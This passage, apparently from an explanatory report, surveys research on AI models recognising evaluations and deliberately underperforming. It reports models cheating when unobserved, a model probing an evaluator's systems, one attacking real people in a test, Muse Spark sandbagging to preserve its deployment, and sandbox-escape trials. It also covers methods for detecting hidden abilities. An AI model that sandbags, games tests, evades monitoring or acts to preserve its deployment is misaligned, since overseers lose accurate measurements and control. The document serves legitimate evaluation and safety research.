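The models also often mistook real use for a test. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions and, on average, answered "test" about half the time. Their answers depended partly on which model had written the replies in the session. This explained about 11% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. The average score was 0.41 for sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.60 for sessions with Gemini models. Asking the judging model to rewrite the last few replies did not remove the effect.

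The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind transcripts from two benchmarks, it almost never said they were tests. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it said "test" more than 89% of the time. Using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower measured recognition by up to 0.08. An evaluator who words questions poorly will therefore underestimate what the model can notice, which is the elicitation problem again.

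*EvalDetectBench* treats its results as an upper limit on how often models spot tests unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly, and a model that hides its abilities might begin by hiding its ability to spot tests.

### What models notice without being asked

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models recognised that they were being tested, both when asked and when not asked. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran the test and simulated the users and software tools.

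The table shows how often two of the models mentioned, without prompting, that they might be in a test.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5. But when the researchers asked directly, it was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from real use, by 2 to 3% on some kinds of task. Fewer mentions therefore do not mean that a model has stopped noticing tests.

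The researchers also tried to make their tests harder to recognise. They copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and compared these simulated sessions with records of AISI staff using the real program. On everyday coding tasks, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulated session, and the best was right 62% of the time. The real records all came from Sonnet 4.5, so differences in writing style could have affected the comparison, given what *EvalDetectBench* found.

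Even in the improved setting, the sabotage tests looked more like tests than real use did, probably because of the task itself. Many of the risks that worry evaluators arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so being given such work is evidence of a test. Souly and colleagues point out that this would not matter if models were given the same tasks in real use, because they would be equally likely to treat those as tests.

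More recent models very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a system reliably follows its intended goals. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same findings, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

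Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it counts only cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The 96% comes from a different test and includes cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test but did not act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic's figure was produced. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with a score of 6 or more counting towards the figure. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 36% on this measure and Opus 5 reached 32%.

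Neither figure shows in which direction, or by how much, the results would change if the model believed the situation was real. This is the post's main criticism of Anthropic's results.

### Whether suspicion changes what a model does

OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. To measure the effect, researchers have to change whether a model believes it is being evaluated while keeping the task the same.

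In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models worked on long tasks and had to respond properly to things like warnings and restrictions. All six succeeded less often in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

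Telling an agent the aim of an evaluation changed its success rate substantially, and the correct aim had the opposite effect from an incorrect one. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong aim. For example, a model that identifies persistence as the aim of a test might continue despite a warning that would stop it in real use.

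*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on how often Claude models cheated on a task designed to tempt them. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

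This seems to conflict with the null result from Hsu and Arnesen, but the added line also described what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked because it stated an aim. The author calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment, chosen because the same change had been the most revealing in earlier work.

Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning directly, as they did in an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website. The model behaved covertly more often when they removed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. Neither edit changed the behaviour completely, perhaps because the model was also using signs of a test beyond its visible reasoning.

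Persuading a model that nobody is watching is harder. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) instructed two models to pursue a hidden goal only when they thought they would not be caught, then told them in the prompt that monitoring was off. The models often suspected a trick, so the researchers fine-tuned them on invented documents that made the claim more believable. The table shows how often the models misbehaved when the prompt said that monitoring was off.

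| Model and behaviour | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 hides a company's bad practices from a customer | 11% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 cheats on coding tests | 16% | 58% |
| Kimi K2.6 cheats on other coding tasks | 39% | 100% |

DeepSeek V3.1 believed the claim in 48% of its responses before fine-tuning and 84% afterwards. It never cheated when it doubted the claim or when the prompt stated that monitoring was on, either before or after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the change in belief caused most of the change in behaviour. The evidence for Kimi K2.6, in the last row of the table, is less clear because fine-tuning also raised its rate of cheating under monitoring from 3% to 32%.

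These findings make null results from prompts harder to interpret. A sentence in a prompt may have no effect because the model doesn't believe it, or because the model had already guessed it. Hsu and Arnesen's agents may have suspected they were being tested before anyone told them.

The effect in this experiment also depended on the instructions to pursue a hidden goal. Haroen and colleagues first tried 13 open-weight reasoning models without these instructions, and none reliably behaved well when it suspected oversight and misbehaved when it didn't. Some models' honesty kept them from misbehaving, and others misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test.

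A model's stated belief may not be the real reason for its behaviour. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model which misbehaves in an apparent simulation would behave well outside one.

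All of these experiments concern what a model chooses to do. They do not show whether a model would answer more physics questions correctly if it thought nobody was marking them. How suspecting a test affects a model's capability scores is still largely an open question.

Cheating can distort a capability score if the scoring program counts it as success. In one case, AISI set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It caused no damage, but if it had found the answer there, it could have received credit for solving the task.

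### Deliberate underperformance

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that models can hide abilities when told to. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing normally on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the prompt contained a password, and got models to aim for a chosen score. These experiments show that a low score does not prove low ability, but they do not show that any model has hidden an ability on its own.

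The evidence was similar at the end of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously, according to a summary in the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

The 2026 case study by Souly and colleagues is a more direct check, because the four models it tested could sabotage the research by doing it badly, and nobody told them to. An automated grader flagged some attempts as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. The researchers therefore found no sabotage by any of the models. They note that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, and these models could often tell that the scenarios were tests.

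*where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a later and more worrying case. In tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, Meta's Muse Spark sandbagged to preserve its deployment. It also mentioned tests more often than any model Apollo had seen before. In its reasoning, it named Apollo and METR and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps designed to tempt a model to misbehave.

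This probably falls between instructed and spontaneous sandbagging. Underperforming to preserve deployment makes sense only if a high score would put the deployment at risk, so the scenario presumably gave the model a reason to fail without telling it to. The model also knew that the scenario was artificial and may have been playing along. The result still weakens the reassurance from 2025, because a real capability test could give a model the same reason to fail. For example, a developer might announce that it will restrict any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test.

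Refusals also lower scores, but evaluators can see them and count them separately. 凤凰网 describes an AISI test in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, without setting off an alarm. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, but it refused to take part in 64% of its runs. If refusals were equally common in that sandbox, counting them as failures would give a success rate of about 16%. The 45% figure is closer to the model's capability, and the 16% figure is closer to what it would do if someone simply asked.

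Evaluators cannot easily distinguish sandbagging, in which a model fails on purpose, from a lack of skill, because both produce the same wrong answer. Asking more questions does not help if the model keeps failing on purpose.

### When the test reaches the model

Even with fixed weights, a model's chance of success can change between questions if it keeps notes from earlier sessions or can search the web. The model may also have learned the answers in training if developers used web pages that discuss the test.

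Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) discusses BrowseComp, a test of how well models can find obscure information on the web. The test's answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a model can come across them in its search results while taking the test.

Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. This took skill, but not the skill at finding obscure facts that BrowseComp is supposed to measure. A pass could therefore mean that the model had either found the fact by searching or decrypted the answer.

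In this case, recognising the test raised the score. In Hsu and Arnesen's safety tests, models that recognised a test but misjudged its aim seem to have scored lower. So an evaluator who knows only that a model recognises a test cannot tell whether to correct the score up or down.

Contamination can look like progress when evaluators reuse a test. In the earlier example, leaks of a fifth of the answers raised the model's score from 50% to 60%. If two-fifths had leaked by the following year, the same model would score 70%. Under the one-parameter item response formula, its estimated ability would be about 0.85 higher than before the leaks, although its weights had not changed. A forecaster would see a steady upward trend and might expect it to continue.

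Anthropic also discusses contamination between agents. If agents leave traces of their work where later agents can find them, the test could become easier even if no person publishes the answers. Each periscope look might have made a ship more alert, but it did not make the ship's range easier to measure the next time.

Test designers often put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. The string does little to stop a model from finding an answer in a live search. Evaluators can block known pages or write new questions, but they have to calibrate new questions before anyone can compare the results with earlier ones.

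### When developers train towards the test

Developers watch benchmark scores closely, and a high score helps to sell a model. They may choose training data that resembles a popular benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. They can do either without seeing the answers. The model may become better at that kind of question, but the benchmark stops being a fair sample of the wider ability.

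Suppose a model scores 60% on both a public coding benchmark and a varied set of other coding tasks. After more training, the next version scores 80% on the benchmark and 65% on the other tasks. If the questions within each set are equally difficult, the one-parameter formula gives a rise in ability of 0.98 on the benchmark and 0.21 on the other tasks. Someone who looked only at the benchmark would overestimate progress on the other tasks almost fivefold.

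The unreliable coding benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.5's better-than-predicted coding score, both described earlier, could be examples. But a score above the prediction does not prove that a developer trained towards the benchmark, because the model may be better at coding than at other things. Outsiders rarely know enough about the training to tell which explanation is right.

The same problem affects tests of conduct. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, discusses the risks of contamination or "Goodharting". The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people target it. If a developer trains a model to resist artificial temptations and then tests it with similar ones, a good result may not carry over to temptations that look different.

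Fable 5.2's results fit this pattern. On a benchmark of such temptations, it cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice judged that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The benchmark therefore seems to overstate how much honesty improved.

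It is unclear whether this result comes from training on similar temptations or from the model recognising the test. Recognition is plausible because the added line about a benchmark sharply cut Fable 5.2's cheating. If the model is recognising tests, making them look more like real use should raise the cheating rate. If the developer trained it on similar temptations, the rate should also rise on unfamiliar kinds of temptation, even when the model can tell that they are tests.

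Evaluators can use new questions to distinguish contamination from training towards a test. A model that has memorised leaked answers should do worse on new questions of the same type. A model whose developers trained it on that type of question will probably do well on them too, and its weakness will show only on different tasks that need the same ability.

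## What repeated scores show when a system may hold back

An evaluator who has asked an unchanging model thousands of questions might argue that the estimate of the model's ability has converged on its true capability. The evaluator uses each batch of answers to correct the estimate. The corrections have become smaller, the score on each new batch is close to the prediction, and the average residual is now almost zero.

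The estimate has converged on the model's performance under these conditions, but treating that performance as the model's capability requires two more assumptions. The first is that errors average out. Random errors do, but deliberate failures all lower the score. The second is that the model tries equally hard on every subject. If it did, the evaluator could measure its effort on harmless questions and correct for any shortfall on dangerous ones. But a model that holds back only on hacking questions would seem fully cooperative on the rest.

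### Two models with the same score

Suppose one model can solve 40% of a set of tasks and always tries. A second can solve 80% but withholds half of its successes at random. Both have a 40% chance of passing a randomly chosen task.

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of either model's score is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. If the evaluator predicts 40% for the next 1,000 questions, each model will probably score between 37% and 43%. With 10,000 questions, both standard errors fall to 0.5 points. The evaluator therefore can't use small residuals to tell the models apart.

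The score depends on two unknown quantities:

score = capability × share of successes that the model does not withhold

A score of 40% could come from a model that can solve only 40% of the tasks, or from one that can solve all of them but holds back on 60%. More scores of the same kind will not separate the model's ability from how much it holds back, just as more bearings taken from a stationary submarine would not separate a ship's range from its speed.

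### Ten failures in a row

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can do a particular task. If it can, it always succeeds when it tries, and if it can't, it always fails. The evaluator asks ten times and the model fails every time.

What this shows depends on how a capable model would withhold. It might have a 50% chance of withholding on each attempt, independent of the others. Or there might be a 50% chance that it withholds on every attempt and a 50% chance that it never does. The table gives the probability that the model is capable in each case.

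| Failures so far | Capable model decides on each attempt | Capable model decides once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 33% |

In the first case, a capable model would fail ten times in a row only once in 1,024 series, so the failures are strong evidence of inability. In the second, the first failure rules out a capable model that has decided to try. That leaves a model that is incapable or one that always withholds, and either would fail every time. As *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) explains, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their odds unchanged.

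The evaluator usually won't know which case applies. If there is a 90% chance that a capable model would decide on each attempt whether to hold back, and a 10% chance that it would decide once for all attempts, ten failures leave a 4.8% probability that the model is capable. That is about 50 times the probability if a capable model were certain to decide on each attempt, and another thousand failures would hardly lower it.

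The figure of one third also depends on the assumption that a capable model is as likely to withhold as not. If only 1 capable model in 100 would withhold, the probability would settle at about 1%. Someone who thinks sandbagging is rare can reasonably be reassured by repeated failures, but mostly because of that prior belief, which the failures cannot test.

### Why success is better evidence than failure

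A model must be capable of a task to complete it, but it can fail on purpose. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore describes completed tasks as a lower bound on capability. In the first example, each model scored 40%, so each can solve at least about 40% of the tasks and may be able to solve more.

A success doesn't show capability if the answer was leaked, the model had help with the crucial step, or the response was marked correct by mistake. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) notes that replacing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the responses stay the same. Luck is easier to account for. If a capable model always passes a question with four options and any other model guesses, one pass raises the probability that a model is capable from 50% to 80%, and five passes on separate questions raise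 it to 99.9%.

A system may fail a task because of poor elicitation or because it is holding back. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have brought out previously unseen abilities in models, sometimes long after their release.

This difference between success and failure affects how evaluators should spend their time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that evaluators need large samples to measure a system's average performance, but not to find out what it can achieve. With only a few attempts, they can also remove obstacles by hand, such as a broken server or a test meant to keep out bots. Ten varied attempts with this help may reveal more about what the system can do than 1,000 identical ones.

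However, evaluators have no obvious point at which to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that some way of improving a model's performance will always remain. It suggests aiming for the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a similar amount of work, but doesn't specify how much work evaluators should do.

### A blind trial of detection methods

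To tell a model that hides an ability from one that lacks it, an evaluator needs a test on which the two would behave differently. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) evaluated several candidate tests in a contest between two teams. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were underperforming and on which tasks.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, did worse unless the prompt contained a password. The red team knew the password, so it could confirm that the hidden ability existed. The tasks included coding, science questions, noughts and crosses, and a set of hacking puzzles. Cedar underperformed on many of these tasks and Oak only on the hacking puzzles. The other three models were benign, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

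The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. The table shows how probable the team thought it was that each model was a sandbagger.

| Model | Truth | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
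| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The percentages probably exaggerate the team's real beliefs, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.

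Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had and knew to be benign, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it wrongly took Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

New prompts did not show which models were sandbagging, because they also raised the scores of benign models, sometimes even when the prompt was irrelevant. When asked outright, the sandbaggers gave incriminating answers no more often than the others. In a separate experiment, *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. One version of Llama made false admissions on three questions and a smaller version on six, while three other ordinary models made none.

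The blue team had done better in an easier trial game, where it caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the benign models. The final game is better evidence about a developer who trains a model to fool an evaluator than about a model that starts to sandbag without such training. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate general detection rates from ten models across both games and a single blue team.

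### Training on correct answers

The most successful method in the second phase was to train a model on one correct demonstration of a task and see whether its score on that task rose. One demonstration was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak. Cedar's scores rose sharply, with larger gains on the tasks where it had held back more. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking puzzles, but a check after the game found that Oak would have gained 35 percentage points.

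Earlier papers had similar results. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024) found that a few good demonstrations often recovered a hidden ability, and that reinforcement learning often did too, but less reliably. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that training on correct examples restored suppressed abilities in models where reinforcement learning had failed.

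Training can help distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one in the ten-failures example. After its failures, the model that decides once has a one-in-three chance of being capable. Suppose training would bring out a hidden ability 95% of the time, and would cause a similar rise in a model without the ability 20% of the time. If the score rises, the probability that the model was capable all along increases to 70%; otherwise it falls to 3%.

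With these figures, the method is better at ruling out a hidden ability than at proving that a model was hiding one. Taylor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and recommend that developers concentrate for now on removing possible sandbagging. But a score that stays low is reassuring only if the training is known to work. If the training would bring out a hidden ability only half the time, the probability that the model is hiding one would still be 24% after its score failed to rise. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back on its own.

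The training also has to match the task. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its scores on others, but Oak, which held back selectively, showed almost no improvement on other tasks. Evaluators therefore need correct answers for the kind of task they are worried about, and they may not have them for open-ended research or work no person has done.

### Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

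A model that improves after training may have learned something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) raises this objection about demonstrations in particular, because good demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

In the auditing game, training on a single game of noughts and crosses took most models, including benign ones, to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had just seen. Baobab, also benign, gained 10 points on the science questions. Even Oak's rise is ambiguous, because training raised its score by 35 points and the password raised it by only 13. Either training taught Oak something or the password did not bring out everything it could do.

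One reply is that a single example usually contains too little information to teach a broad skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model learns. For each training example, the method takes the model's surprise at the correct answer just before it trains on that example, and subtracts the average surprise that remains after all the training. It then adds up these differences. Surprise is measured in bits, and a model guessing blindly among four options has 2 bits of surprise at the correct answer.

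Suppose one model guesses on the first example and answers everything correctly from then on, absorbing about 2 bits. Another model's surprise falls steadily from 2 bits to zero over 1,000 examples, so it absorbs about 1,000 bits. Both start and finish with the same scores, but the first probably had the skill already. *Bits That Count* found this sort of difference in language models. When training brought out an existing ability, a few bits from one example were often enough to produce much of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap left after pretraining.

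The noughts and crosses result limits this reply, because a few winning moves also contain very little information. Evaluators can guard against this problem by testing on problems that can't be solved by copying the demonstration. They can also give the same training to a model known to lack the ability, though the blue team's benign comparison model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks.

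Another approach is to train a model without telling it which answers are right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers at random. In one experiment, they replaced the maths questions with meaningless text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The rewards carried no information about correct answers, so they can't have taught the model the maths.

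A large rise in score after light training shows that an ability was within easy reach, but not that the model was holding back. Mao and colleagues studied copies of models saved during ordinary training. Two copies both scored 3.5% on arithmetic, but after the same further training, which rewarded correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Presumably neither was sandbagging, but the second was much closer to being able to do the task.

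A decision about misuse may not depend on whether the model was hiding a dangerous skill or learned it during testing. If one demonstration gives a model the skill, someone with few resources could probably provide a similar demonstration, so the developer should plan for the higher score. The difference between hiding and learning matters more for judging whether the model is trustworthy.

### Changing what the model stands to lose

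An evaluator can test whether a model is holding back by asking the same questions while changing the apparent consequences. A model that holds back to avoid a penalty should do better when it believes there is no penalty, while a model that lacks the ability to answer the questions should fail either way.

Haroen and colleagues prompted Kimi K2.6 to act as a sandbagger and gave it data-analysis questions. When they gave it the questions alone, it never underperformed. When they added a note saying that high scores would count as a sign of dangerous ability, it underperformed on 43% of questions. About half of its responses included doubts about the note, and it rarely underperformed in those. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that supported the note, these doubts almost disappeared and it underperformed on 96% of questions.

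The model did the same work properly when nothing was at stake, so it had the ability. The researchers could remove the stakes by deleting the note, because analysing data is not dangerous. A question about making a weapon, however, implies consequences even without a note. An evaluator would have to convince the model that a high score was safe, and a model that remained suspicious would keep failing. Haroen and colleagues therefore treat a change in behaviour as evidence of a hidden tendency, but do not treat the lack of a change as evidence against one.

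### Scores below chance

Psychologists can catch some people who fake memory loss or other impairments by giving them a test with two options per question. Someone who knows nothing should get about half right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right must be recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. The test misses most people who fake, because few of them score that low, but false accusations are rare.

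*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested whether the idea works for language models. Three small models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in all. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Cacioli decided in advance that the method would be worth pursuing if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored clearly below chance when the models were told to underperform.

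None of the three models scored below chance when told to do badly, and the lowest score was 15.6%, where guessing would give about 10%. Two mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse, but it drifted towards options in the middle of the list instead of avoiding correct answers. When Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely answer, the two that had mostly ignored the first instruction fell well below chance. One scored 2.4% in economics, about 4 right out of 167, where guessing would give about 17. These two models could avoid correct answers, but they didn't do so when told only to do badly.

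A second study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotated the order of the answer options on 2,000 questions. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B chose the fifth option about half the time, regardless of its content. It was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was fifth and 4.3% when it was first. When not told to underperform, it scored 38%, so the instruction raised its score on some questions.

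A strong preference for one answer position could therefore be a warning sign even when the score is above chance. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's pattern of answers is valid before interpreting its score, as some personality tests do. But the evidence comes from one small model that followed one explicit instruction. The planned main test of whether the model picked the same position for each individual question after the rotation gave an ambiguous result. Nobody yet knows how often other unusual prompts would produce the same preference in a model that is trying to answer correctly.

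The first example might show neither sign. On questions with four options, a score of 40% is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Measurements inside the model

If a model's answers don't reveal that it is holding back, its internal activity might. In the auditing game, the blue team used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise patterns of internal activity that accompany dishonest statements. The probes correctly gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks and would have improved the team's predictions in the first phase. But they failed on Oak, and some models' harmless habits also set them off. The team could not tell which readings to believe and largely disregarded them.

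After the game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the sandbagging models' weights to see whether it would disrupt the sandbagging more than the underlying ability. They divided the best accuracy with noise by the accuracy without it. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was too small and inconsistent to identify which models were sandbagging.

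An evaluator has to check an internal measurement on cases where the truth is known before trusting it. For an unfamiliar model, the evaluator may have no answers known to be honest to compare with the suspicious ones.

### Comparison with earlier results and ordinary use

Results from a time when the model had no reason to hold back can help distinguish holding back from inability, without access to the model's weights. Suppose the second model in the first example had solved 80% of 200 comparable tasks for ordinary users. The standard error is about 2.8 points, so chance could not plausibly explain a fall to 40% on the test.

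Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared this kind of check with one that uses only the pattern of answers. They prompted models to behave more cautiously than usual on a safety benchmark, either on every question or only on some. The pattern check, which flagged models that failed easy questions while passing hard ones, caught at least 90% of the models prompted to be cautious on some questions. It caught only 35% of those prompted to be cautious on every question, because their answers often resembled those of a model with a different ability.

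Comparing each model with its earlier estimated ability, using 40 questions, caught 84% of the models whose behavior changed on every question. Using both checks caught 94 to 97% of each kind of changed model. These models were acting safer than usual, not hiding a skill, and the researchers expect prompted models to be easier to catch than ones trained to evade detection. Still, the difference between the two checks fits the 40% example, because a change that affects every question looks like a change in ability unless the evaluator knows what the ability was before.

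False alarms limit what an evaluator can conclude from a positive result. The researchers set the pattern check to flag 10% of ordinary models. If 1 model in 100 were holding back, and a check caught 95% of those but also flagged 10% of the others, only about 9% of the flagged models would be holding back. A positive result would therefore justify further investigation but would be weak grounds for accusing a developer.

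A model may also score lower because the provider has changed it, or because the test is harder than ordinary users' work. A record of ordinary use helps only if it covers the skill being tested. Coding and data analysis are very common in ordinary use, so a model that hid its ability at them would have to hide it from paying customers too. Few legitimate users ask for help building a weapon, so for the most dangerous skills there may be no record from ordinary use to compare with the test.
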